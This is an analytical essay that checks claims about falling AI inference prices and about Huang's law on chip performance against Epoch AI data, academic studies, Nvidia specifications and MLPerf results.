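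Altman's example doesn't match OpenAI's prices. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50 when it came out in May 2024, a fivefold fall. Altman may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released that July at $0.26, 1/144 of GPT-4's price. GPT-4o mini did at least as well as GPT-4 on hard science questions and in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, but it scored lower on MMLU, so whether it offered the same "level of AI" depends on the test. The price fell at a rate of 4x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and about 40x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini, so neither fall matches the claim of tenfold a year.

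### Epoch AI's range from 9x to 900x

Epoch AI's study of March 2025 used six tests instead of one. For each test it took the scores of several well-known models as thresholds, listed every model that set a new record for the lowest price at that threshold, and fitted a line to the logarithm of those prices. The rates ranged from 9x to 900x a year. Six of the 21 lines show how much the threshold matters:

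| Level to match | Test | First price | Last price | Months between | Fitted fall a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU | $2.00 | $0.07 | 19 | 9x |
| GPT-3 | MMLU | $60.00 | $0.07 | 34 | 12x |
| GPT-4 | MMLU | $37.50 | $0.18 | 23 | 16x |
| GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | $37.50 | $0.12 | 21 | 40x |
| GPT-4 | Chatbot Arena | $37.50 | $0.07 | 19 | about 75x |
| GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond | $7.50 | $0.12 | 7 | 900x |

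The three lines for GPT-4 start from the same model at the same price. Their rates differ almost fivefold because different cheap models match GPT-4 on different tests. The rate also depends on the fitting method. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the first and last prices alone give a fall of 27x a year, but the fitted line gives 40x because it starts above the first price and ends below the last.

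The figure of 900x a year is extrapolated from a 62-fold fall over seven months, based on four models, and assumes that the same pace would last a full year. The last of the four was Phi 4, a Microsoft model priced at $0.12 in December 2024. It is also the last point on nine of the 21 lines, including the three steepest, so several of the steepest estimated falls depend on whether Phi 4's test scores reflect what it can really do.

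The median of the 21 rates is just under 50x a year. Miessler's *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap* also gives Epoch AI's overall figure as 50x a year, accelerating to 200x after January 2024. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls had all come in the previous year and might not last. Its later summary, published at the end of 2025, reported a more modest fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and qualified its outlook with "If these trends hold up".

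### How the window sets the rate

The price of using a model of a given ability falls in steps, when someone releases a cheaper model or cuts a price. The rate of decline measured between two dates therefore depends on which steps happened between them.

Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025, which Miessler also cites, reported a 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level models. Epoch AI's prices show almost the same fall, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 21x a year. If the measurement starts a little over three months later, after the release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the initial price is $2 and the fall is only about 8x a year for the same level of ability.

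The end date can matter just as much. On 4 February 2025, the cheapest model with GPT-4's MMLU score cost $2.19, so the price had fallen 4.5x a year since GPT-4's launch. The next day Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, which raised the average rate since that launch to 17x a year. Both rates were accurate when measured, but extrapolating them gives very different forecasts.

### What tenfold a year implied for late 2026

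If the price of GPT-3-level text had kept falling tenfold a year from $0.06 per million tokens in November 2024, it would be $0.0006 by late 2026, or about 1.7 billion tokens for a dollar.

The cost of chips makes this very hard to believe. A model with 3 billion parameters needs about 6 billion operations to process a token. An H100 at peak speed could process about 600 million tokens an hour, so at a rental price of $2.50 an hour, each million would cost $0.004. That is seven times the forecast price, and no provider runs its chips at peak speed. A smaller model, newer chips and less precise arithmetic would each lower the cost, but a seller would need nearly all of them together to reach the forecast price, and could add hardly any margin.

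Measured rates point the same way. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, followed the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They worked out what it cost to run a whole test on each model, and grouped the models by their score on GPQA Diamond. In the lowest group the cost fell only 1.7x a year. If the same rate applied to the price per token until late 2026, the two older levels of ability would compare with the forecasts like this:

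| Level on MMLU | Price at the time of the claim | Late 2026 at tenfold a year | Late 2026 at 1.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $0.06 (November 2024) | $0.0006 | about $0.02 |
| GPT-4 | $0.18 (February 2025) | about $0.003 | about $0.07 |

The prices in the last column are extrapolations, not actual offers. But the gaps are large, about 35-fold for GPT-3's level and more than 20-fold for GPT-4's. If the price fell 1.7-fold a year, GPT-3-level text would not cost $0.0006 until about 2033.

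The claim fits the price of GPT-4-level performance better if the count starts at GPT-4's launch. A tenfold fall each year from $37.50 in March 2023 gives $0.008 by late 2026. The price fell faster than that until early 2025, so it could then fall somewhat more slowly and still match the prediction. An actual price of $0.07 would be about nine times the predicted price, or about a year behind.

The cost fell much faster than tenfold a year for the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores that Gundlach and colleagues measured, at 31x a year. Together with the history of GPT-3's price, this suggests that a level of ability becomes cheaper very quickly while it is new and much more slowly once it is old. There is good reason to expect this, because a new ability usually belongs to one or two companies, whose large models and high margins leave plenty of room to cut prices. After a few years, competitors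 have already made most of the cuts, and developers put their effort into better models. Hosting companies also stop offering old models, so the lowest price for a given model sometimes rises. Gundlach and colleagues excluded these increases, which makes the falls they measured slightly faster.

### An index of the whole market

Those calculations follow the cheapest models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, asked instead what happened to prices across everything on sale, and collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models between February 2024 and August 2026. Zhu combined scores from 64 tests into one capability number for each model, *θ*, and fitted

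ln(price) = α + β × θ + δ

where *β* is the premium that more capable models command and *δ* takes a separate value for each month. The change in *δ* from month to month gives the change in price at constant capability. Because the premium shrank over the period, Zhu fitted the equation in overlapping windows of 13 months and joined the results.

Between January 2025 and August 2026, the price at constant capability roughly halved each year, falling by 0.73 a year in natural logarithms. With windows of 7, 13 or 25 months, the annual fall ranged from 0.41 to 0.77.

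These declines are much slower than a tenfold annual fall, which would be 2.3 on the same scale. Part of the difference arises because Zhu's price index covers the whole market, including many models that are poor value. Their sellers have little reason to cut prices if their customers stay. When Zhu tracked individual models over time, their prices fell by only about 10% a year. Customers get most of the benefit of falling prices by switching to newer models.

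The index is therefore only indirect evidence about Appenzeller's and Altman's claims, which concern a fixed level of ability, not the whole market. But it does not show prices continuing to fall tenfold a year. If the price of GPT-3-level text had followed the index from $0.06 in November 2024, it would be about $0.014 by late 2026, more than 20 times the forecast.

Two weaknesses in Zhu's data bias the measured price fall in opposite directions. List prices leave out discounts for large customers, for repeated input and for work that can wait. These discounts have grown, so true prices fell faster than the index. The test scores may exaggerate progress, because Zhu found signs that six of the older tests might have leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it cut the measured fall by 0.49 a year, to about 0.24. The regression depends on the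 gaps between models' scores, and those six tests accounted for much of the gap between generations.

### Smaller models, chips and margins

Most of the fall in the price of GPT-3-level text came from using smaller models. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the model that matched it for $0.06 has 3 billion. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its number of parameters, the smaller size accounts for a factor of 58 in the 1,000-fold fall. That leaves a factor of 17 over three years, or 2.6 a year, for chips, software, cheaper arithmetic and lower margins combined.

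Some causes of the price decline can't repeat indefinitely. Appenzeller expected providers to move from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic, which would make a chip at least four times as productive but leave few bits to remove. He attributed the smaller models largely to overtraining, which gives diminishing returns. He also credited open models, which rival hosting companies can all offer, with reducing margins, but margins can shrink only until the price reaches the cost.

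Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes with a regression. For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on a test by the price of those tokens, and fitted

ln(cost of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

where *t* is time in years. The term in the middle allows for differences in score, so the cost at a fixed score falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. In the main version they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

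To estimate the effect of competition, they ran the same regression on open models alone. Anyone can host an open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster across all models than among open ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking margins. They then divided out the improvement in chips. The rest is algorithmic progress, broadly defined to include smaller models, better training data and more efficient software.

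| Annual fall in cost at a fixed score | GPQA Diamond | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| of which shrinking margins | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| of which better chips | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| of which algorithms and smaller models | 3.2x | 3.3x |

The three parts multiply to the total. The estimates for algorithms agree well and are close to the 3x a year that Epoch AI gives for training, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for the total is 2.4x to 11.5x on GPQA Diamond and 5.3x to 25.9x on AIME. The intervals for open models overlap with these so much that the effect of competition on GPQA Diamond could easily be zero. A third test, of software engineering, had only 13 usable data points, and its interval ran from a price increase to a 32-fold fall.

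The allowance for chips also looks slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, as if the price of a given amount of computation fell 30% a year. But in the source they cite, performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Dividing by 1.3 to match would raise the part attributed to algorithms to about 3.5x.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' first attempt, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, had found much less agreement between estimates. The price of the cheapest open models fell by a factor of 7 to 28 a year, depending on the level of ability, but a regression on all open models gave a factor of only 3 to 4. They thought that competition explained much of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold yearly falls in Epoch AI's study, and that these falls were already slowing. Input tokens had also become cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, which matters for reasoning models because they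 generate far more tokens than they take in.

Providers may also have kept prices down by selling at a loss. Zhu describes the market as having subsidised and strategic pricing. If so, a price can fall because investors are covering more of the cost. Miessler cites a projection that OpenAI would spend $115 billion more than it earned by 2029, though much of that would go on training and research.

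### The price of a finished task

People who use a model to write a program or solve a problem want the result, and the number of tokens it takes has changed a great deal:

price of a task = price per token × tokens used

Reasoning models use so many tokens that the number used can grow faster than the price per token falls. In November 2024, Appenzeller noted that o1, then OpenAI's leading model, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. Because o1 was a reasoning model, it also needed many more tokens.

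Gundlach and colleagues' figures already include the extra tokens, because they are based on the cost of a complete test. At a fixed score, that cost fell 5x to 10x a year, which is lower than most of Epoch AI's rates. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for the difference: they counted the extra tokens; their data began in April 2024, after the steepest early falls; and they had almost ten times as many models per test.

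Over the same period, even as the price of a fixed level of ability fell, the cost of running a test on whichever model was best at it rose 3x to 18x a year. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to have its o3 model attempt a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI.

Higher spending accounts for some of the progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running GPQA Diamond constant, scores among the models that offered the best value on the test improved only about half as fast. The effect was much smaller on mathematics and software engineering. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly making the models more expensive to run.

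Zhu also tried to measure the price per task, but whether it rose or fell depended on the length of the window. With seven-month windows, the price per token fell by 0.51 a year while the price per task rose by 0.47 (interval −0.45 to 1.39). With 13-month windows, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. The series covered only 17 months, and Zhu measured each model's token use only once. Zhu therefore claims only that the two prices diverged, not that the price per task rose, and calls the size of the gap imprecise.

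Token use can also fall, because developers have trained some newer models to reach the same answer with fewer tokens. The price per token doesn't reflect this saving.

### Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that rising token use is a lasting economic problem. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but each customer has to pay for the tokens they use. In his view, reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so the improvement also makes each task cost more.

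Ord supported this with OpenAI's charts for o1. When the model used 100 times more compute to answer, its score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, which was half as large an improvement on the scale he used. On that scale, matching the first improvement through training alone would take 10,000 times more compute. If developers run out of affordable ways to expand training, they would have to rely on spending more each time someone uses the model.

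Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the burden lasts. Ord compared models that were the best available at release, so he didn't count how much cheaper each ability later became. Epoch AI estimates that this price falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In its example, at the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also thinks that the 10,000-fold figure rests on too little data, because OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that later training methods are probably more efficient.

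Epoch AI's main example is the cost of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5x a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Since the number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, the price per token must have nearly tripled, so anyone tracking only token prices would have concluded that reaching this score was getting more expensive.

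In the same reply, Epoch AI withdrew some of its support for the study behind the 9x to 900x range. It said the earlier data left out reasoning models and were probably unusually vulnerable to developers training models for the tests. Its newer estimate may have a milder version of the same problem. Small models trained on a larger model's answers often do better on tests than in practice, and below some size a model may be unable to do long, varied tasks.

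The disagreement is largely about which customer is considered. Someone who is happy with last year's ability pays much less each year, as Epoch AI says, but a company that always needs the best model does not. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates, after one year the old frontier costs a fifth to a tenth of its original price, and the new frontier costs 3 to 18 times that original price. The newest ability therefore costs 15 to 180 times as much as the previous year's.

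Whether rising bills are a burden depends on what customers get for them. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two reasons for the rise: a model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on larger tasks that need more. Redwood believes larger tasks explain most of the increase. It compared the cost of frontier models with human pay for tasks that each model completes about half the time, and found that the models cost roughly 3% as much. That share had not risen as the tasks got longer. The real saving is smaller because someone has to check the work of a model that fails half the time, but the models would still be much cheaper even if customers paid for several attempts.

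A compute shortage could push prices up in a way these trends don't capture. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage is likely if current trends continue, particularly for long tasks that models carry out on their own. It predicts that the price of the best models will rise for those willing to pay, while most people move to smaller models that soon match today's best. In that case, the price of a given level of ability would keep falling even as the newest abilities became more expensive.

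### Gartner's forecast for 2030

The research and consulting company Gartner (2026) forecast in March that running a language model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years means the cost falls by a factor of 1.6 each year on average. If it fell tenfold every year, it would drop by 99.999% over those five years.

The two rates measure different things. Gartner kept model size fixed, so its forecast leaves out the saving from replacing a large model with a small one that does the same work, which was the largest part of the fall at GPT-3's level. Gartner expects the reduction to come from better chips and infrastructure, fuller use of those chips, specialised hardware, improved model designs and moving some work onto users' own devices. If chips' performance per dollar rises 30% a year, that would account for a factor of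 3.7 in the tenfold fall by 2030, and the other changes would have to account for the remaining factor of 2.7.

Gartner also forecasts the provider's cost rather than the customer's price, and expects providers to keep some of the savings. It says that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) use 5 to 30 times more tokens per task than an ordinary chatbot. It therefore expects total spending on running models to rise even as each token gets cheaper.

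Outsiders will find the forecast difficult to score in 2030 because providers rarely publish their costs and the result differs considerably between Gartner's two scenarios, one with the newest chips and one with a mix of old and new. "Over 90%" is also only a minimum, so a much faster fall would count as a success. Gartner earns money from advising on the problem it describes, just as a16z earns money from the start-ups that cheap tokens make possible, though that is no reason to think the number is wrong. Gartner used the announcement to advertise reports for paying clients and to warn product managers against relying on cheap tokens.

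## Huang's law and the measured performance of AI chips

The price of using a model depends partly on how much computation its chips deliver. In its best-known form, Huang's law is the claim that the performance of AI chips doubles every year, while the doubling time in Moore's law is two years. It is named after Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which took most of the money spent on AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Much of the data behind it comes from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist.

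### From 25-fold to 40-million-fold

Huang announced "a new law" at Nvidia's conference in 2018. He said that Nvidia's graphics chips had made simulations of molecular dynamics 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's law gave a tenfold gain over the same time. The newsletter The Chip Letter reproduces the passage, which doesn't mention AI. The tenfold figure assumes a doubling every 18 months. A doubling every two years would have given only a 5.7-fold gain, making the chips' lead over Moore's law larger.

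Tekla Perry of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum named Huang's law. *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law* reports that Huang thought it was time to count advances in architecture, memory, algorithms and the connections between chips, as well as in circuits.

In 2020 Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal applied the name Huang's law to AI. Using Dally's data, he reported that Nvidia's chips had become 317 times faster at an important class of AI calculations between November 2012 and May 2020. His article defines the law as performance more than doubling every two years, but describes the 317-fold rise as more than doubling every year. Over ten years, performance grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years and about 1,000-fold if it doubles every year.

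Dally's own charts show how fast a single chip runs a trained model, which is called inference. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, Dally (2022) described the 317-fold rise as taking eight years and concluded that performance was doubling every year. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, presented at the Hot Chips conference, Dally (2023) added the H100 and arrived at a 1,000-fold rise in ten years. That chart runs from the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations a second, to the H100, at 4,000 trillion.

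| Version | Gain | Annual factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, as Huang stated it | 10x in 5 years | 1.6x | 18 months |
| Huang, 2018 | 25x in 5 years | 1.9x | 13 months |
| Mims, 2020 | 317x in 7.5 years | 2.2x | 11 months |
| Dally, 2022 | 317x in 8 years | 2.1x | 12 months |
| Dally, 2023 | 1,000x in 10 years | 2.0x | 12 months |
| The same 1,000x, as The Chip Letter dates it | 1,000x in 11 years | 1.9x | 13 months |

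Dally's charts describe the past. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* turned them into a forecast, reporting that Dally had proposed a law that predicts 1,000-fold gains every ten years. This went only slightly beyond his slides, since he had ended in 2022 with the question "How do we keep doubling?" and a list of answers. *Heeding Huang's Law*, Merritt's account of the 2023 talk for Nvidia's blog, reports that Dally was confident the law would continue. The natural reading is that he expected performance to keep doubling every year, though he gave no rate or end date and didn't promise this.

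The newest claim is far larger. Wccftech credits Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, with 40 million times more compute in ten years, or 5.8x a year. A single Rubin chip in its fastest mode is about 2,300 times as fast as the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016. The remaining factor of about 17,000 must come from connecting more chips or from measuring something else.

### Where the 1,000x came from

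Dally labelled his chart in trillions of 8-bit integer operations a second, but the figures for 2012 and 2015 are for 32-bit numbers, and those for 2016 and 2017 are for 16-bit numbers. The last two figures, for the A100 and H100, assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips the half of a model's parameters that have been set to zero. Without sparsity, the H100 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, half the figure on the chart. Only the 2018 figure, for the Turing chip, is for 8-bit operations without sparsity.

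A customer whose model works equally well with 8-bit numbers gets the benefit of the smaller format, so there is a case for counting it. But the format can shrink only so far. Dally divided the gain into four parts:

| Source | Gain in ten years | Annual factor | Share of the gain on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 1.32x | 40% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 1.29x | 37% |
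| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 1.10x | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2x | 1.07x | 10% |

Going from 32 bits to 8 makes numbers four times shorter, but the gain is larger because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks much faster than the numbers do. By Dally's figures, multiplying two 8-bit integers takes about 1/18 of the energy and 1/27 of the chip area needed to multiply two 32-bit floating-point numbers. After those two halvings, Nvidia has made a third, to 4 bits, and two more would leave a single bit. Later halvings have also brought smaller gains, with both the A100 and Rubin only twice as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

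The gain from complex instructions is nearly exhausted too. A chip uses about 30 picojoules of energy to fetch and decode any instruction. In older chips, a typical instruction multiplied two numbers and added a third, which took 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead was 20 times the useful work. A newer instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers, which takes 160 picojoules, with the same overhead. This cuts the total energy needed for the same amount of useful work by a factor of about 18. Removing all the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by less than another 1.2x.

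In principle, a chip could use sparsity to skip three quarters or nine tenths of the parameters instead of half. But in 2022 Dally wrote that getting a real energy saving from sparsity was "surprisingly difficult", because handling the irregular pattern of the remaining work easily uses more energy than skipping operations saves.

Only the manufacturing process resembles Moore's law, and at 2.5x in ten years it would take seven and a half years to double performance. Joel Hruska, a critic quoted in The Chip Letter, argued in 2020 that Huang's law can't exist independently of Moore's law. Dally's figures, which seem to refute him, probably understate how much the process contributed, because they appear to count only the direct effect of smaller transistors on speed and energy use. The process also gave chip designers more transistors, about 80 billion in the H100 compared with about 7 billion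 in the K20X, and they needed the extra ones for the units that carry out the complex instructions.

### The same decade at constant precision

Without the gains from number formats and sparsity, Dally's 1,000x becomes 31x in ten years, or 1.4x a year. This is the pace of Moore's law with a two-year doubling. The chips also grew and used more power, from 300 watts for the K20X's generation to 700 for the H100 by Dally's figures, so part of the gain came from using more silicon and electricity:

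| Gain from the K20X to the H100 | As Dally charts it | At constant precision, without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1,000x (2.0x a year) | 31x (1.4x a year) |
| Per watt | about 430x (1.8x a year) | 13x (1.3x a year) |
| Per transistor | about 90x (1.6x a year) | 2.8x (1.1x a year) |

The right-hand column relies on Dally's round numbers. Nvidia's specifications provide a more direct check, because they allow each format to be followed separately. This table gives speeds in trillions of operations a second, without sparsity except in the last row:

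| Format | K20X (2012) | V100 (2017) | Turing (2018) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.95 | 15 | – | – | – | 130 | 1.3x |
| 16-bit | – | 125 | 130 | 312 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.5x |
| 8-bit | – | – | 261 | 624 | 2,000 | 17,500 | 1.7x |
| Dally's series, extended to Rubin | 3.94 | 125 | 261 | 1,248 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 2.0x |

Performance has grown faster for shorter number formats, because Nvidia has given more of each new chip to the formats that AI developers want. Only the last row of the table grows as fast as Huang's law predicts, and it does so because it changes number format between chips. Its Rubin figure is for 4-bit numbers.

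The growth rate also depends on when Dally switches to a new number format. The A100 could already perform 2,496 trillion 4-bit integer operations a second with sparsity, but Dally charted its 8-bit speed. Rubin is 40 times faster than that 8-bit speed but only 20 times faster than the 4-bit speed, which would lower the growth since 2020 from 1.85x to 1.65x a year. Dally's choice was reasonable if few models could work with 4-bit integers in 2020, but in that case the growth reflects developers learning to make models work with less precise numbers as well as improvements in the chips.

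Memory speed has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. When a model generates text, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Chips of the K20X's generation could read 250 billion bytes a second and the H100 could read 3.4 trillion, a gain of less than 14x over the decade in which performance on Dally's chart rose 1,000-fold. Rubin's memory reads 19.2 trillion bytes a second according to Nvidia, or 22 trillion according to Wccftech's table. Even the lower figure implies that memory speed grew 1.5x a year after the H100, faster than in the decade before.

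### What a dollar buys

A chip that is twice as fast saves no money if it costs twice as much. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI studied the price-performance, measured in FLOP/s per dollar, of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. They found that it had doubled every 2.46 years, or grown 1.33x a year, and concluded that Huang's law strongly overstated the trend.

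| Chips | Number | Doubling time in years (95% interval) | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 32-bit | 470 | 2.46 (2.24 to 2.72) | 1.33x |
| All with 16-bit figures | 91 | 2.30 (1.69 to 3.62) | 1.35x |
| Used in machine learning research | 26 | 2.07 (1.54 to 3.13) | 1.40x |
| Best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 (2.54 to 3.52) | 1.26x |

None of the intervals comes close to the 1.08-year doubling in Huang's 2018 claim. The chips used in machine learning improved somewhat faster, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought this might only mean that laboratories had started buying better chips. The overall result matched the 2.5-year doubling time that Cotra had assumed in 2020.

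Later data support the figure for what it measures. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed at 16-bit precision had grown 36% a year. An updated version quoted by The Chip Letter gives 32% a year, a doubling every 2.5 years. Both rates are for speed, but Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had found that price-performance grew at a similar rate.

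However, measuring every chip in the same number format leaves out much of what AI developers pay for. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also uses 32-bit speeds, with dollars adjusted for inflation, and notes that newer chips often support faster but less precise formats. A developer planning to train a model with 8-bit numbers would underestimate the gain from new hardware by using such a series.

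Epoch AI has since measured price-performance using a method that falls between the two approaches. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that doubles its speed only by halving the bits per number shows no improvement. It also weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%) between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives slower growth of 40% a year, or 2.5-fold over 2.75 years.

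The price-performance of AI chips improves in steps, as the price of using a model does, so the rate depends on the period measured. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly getting H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation.

Over five years, computation per dollar grows about fourfold at 33% a year, sevenfold at 49%, and 32-fold if it doubles every year. A company that budgeted for a large cluster using Huang's law would therefore run out of money long before it had the chips it expected.

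Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than speed, partly because prices have risen. Epoch AI finds that the GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 200 times as fast as the P100 from 2016 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys 37 times as much performance. Speed grew about 1.8x a year and performance per dollar about 1.5x. Some of the higher price pays for more silicon and memory, and some is Nvidia's profit. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, but that comparison uses what Google pays its suppliers for the TPU, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin.

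### Scoring the law since the H100

Dally's chart puts the H100 ten years after a 2012 chip, which dates it to 2022. If performance doubles every year, four years of doubling should make Rubin 16 times as fast as the H100. Counting from Dally's 2023 talk would give only three years of doubling, or an eightfold rise.

| Trillion operations a second | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin | Rubin ÷ H100 | The same, per watt | The same, per transistor |
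|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest format, with sparsity | 4,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 12.5x | 3.8x | 3.0x |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 2,000 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 8.8x | 2.7x | 2.1x |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 4.0x | 1.2x | 0.95x |

Rubin's headline figures show 12.5x growth in four years, which beats the eightfold target but misses the sixteenfold one. That is 1.9x a year, close to Huang's law. The 8-bit figure also just beats the eightfold target, without help from a new number format. At 16 bits, Rubin is four times as fast as the H100, exactly what Moore's law would give over four years. But it has 336 billion transistors, by Wccftech's count, and uses 2,300 watts, so 16-bit speed per transistor has fallen slightly and speed per watt has barely risen.

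The unit on Dally's chart is 8-bit integer operations a second. Wccftech's table lists Rubin at 250 trillion, an eighth of the H100's speed without sparsity. Rubin is slower on this measure because Nvidia no longer gives much of the chip's space to integer arithmetic, now that developers prefer floating-point formats.

Nvidia says that Rubin is five times as fast at inference as Blackwell, the previous generation, but this compares Rubin's speed with sparsity to Blackwell's speed without it. Rubin's 50,000 trillion operations a second is a figure with sparsity, according to the footnotes in Nvidia's table, while a fivefold gain implies 10,000 for Blackwell, which is its speed without sparsity. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast if both figures include sparsity and 3.5 times as fast if neither does. At 16 bits it is 1.6 times as fast, and it has 1.6 times as many transistors.

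The Chip Letter proposed a weaker form of the law, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate. This fits the 16-bit speeds, which grew 1.5x a year from the V100 to the H100 and 1.4x a year after that. It doesn't fit the 8-bit speeds, which grew about 1.7x a year both before and after the H100.

Hruska suggested waiting until 2030 to judge whether Huang's law was real. If speed kept doubling every year from Rubin, chips would be 16 times as fast as Rubin by then. Halving the number format twice more would provide a factor of four if each halving doubled speed, and growth at the pace of Moore's law would provide the other four. The numbers would then be one bit long and could not be halved again. Nvidia could also use more silicon, as it planned to do with Rubin Ultra, announced in 2025 for the second half of 2027. Rubin Ultra was to have twice Rubin's headline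 speed, but with four large pieces of silicon in each package instead of two.

### Tests on real models

These are all peak speeds, which chips don't reach in practice. MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how quickly systems train and run particular models to a required standard. Companies submit results for their own systems under common rules, which makes MLPerf more independent than a specification sheet, although the companies choose which tests to enter.

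The early results supported Huang's law. Dally's 2023 slides show the H100 training models up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first submission two and a half years earlier, a gain of 2.1x a year. But better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast as it was at first. If both gains came from the same test, the new chip contributed about 2.7x, somewhat less than the 3.2x on Dally's chart.

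Smaller upgrades have fallen short of their specifications. The GB300 has 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the GB200, according to Nvidia. The results for MLPerf Inference v6.0 in Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* allow a comparison of the two on four models, after dividing by the number of chips:

| Model | GB300 (tokens a second per chip) | GB200 (tokens a second per chip) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,661 | 6,752 | 1.28x |
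| gpt-oss 120B | 14,530 | 12,216 | 1.19x |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 271 | 215 | 1.26x |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 15 | 11 | 1.39x |

These ratios are rough, because different companies submitted some of the systems and the DeepSeek-R1 result for the GB300 used 288 chips, compared with 72 for the other system. The Decoder calls the results of that round only partially comparable for similar reasons. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a larger gain in training, up to 1.6x, so the specified figure isn't always too high.

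Rubin entered the inference tests in September 2026. It ran DeepSeek-R1 up to 2.5 times as fast as the GB300 and Qwen3-VL up to 3.7 times as fast, according to electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026), which stresses that these are preview results and that the ratios come from Nvidia. Rubin's specified 4-bit speed without sparsity is 2.3 times the GB300's, so this time the measured gain was larger than the specified one. Faster memory may explain the difference. But Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* notes that Rubin uses 2,300 watts and the GB300 1,400, which reduces the gain per watt to between 1.5x and 2.3x.

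The training results are more modest. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Rubin reached up to twice the GB300's performance per chip. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, found Rubin 2.7 times as fast as the older GB200 at training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips, and 1.9 times as fast at training the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 72 chips. CoreWeave calculated these ratios from its own submissions, and MLCommons has not verified them.

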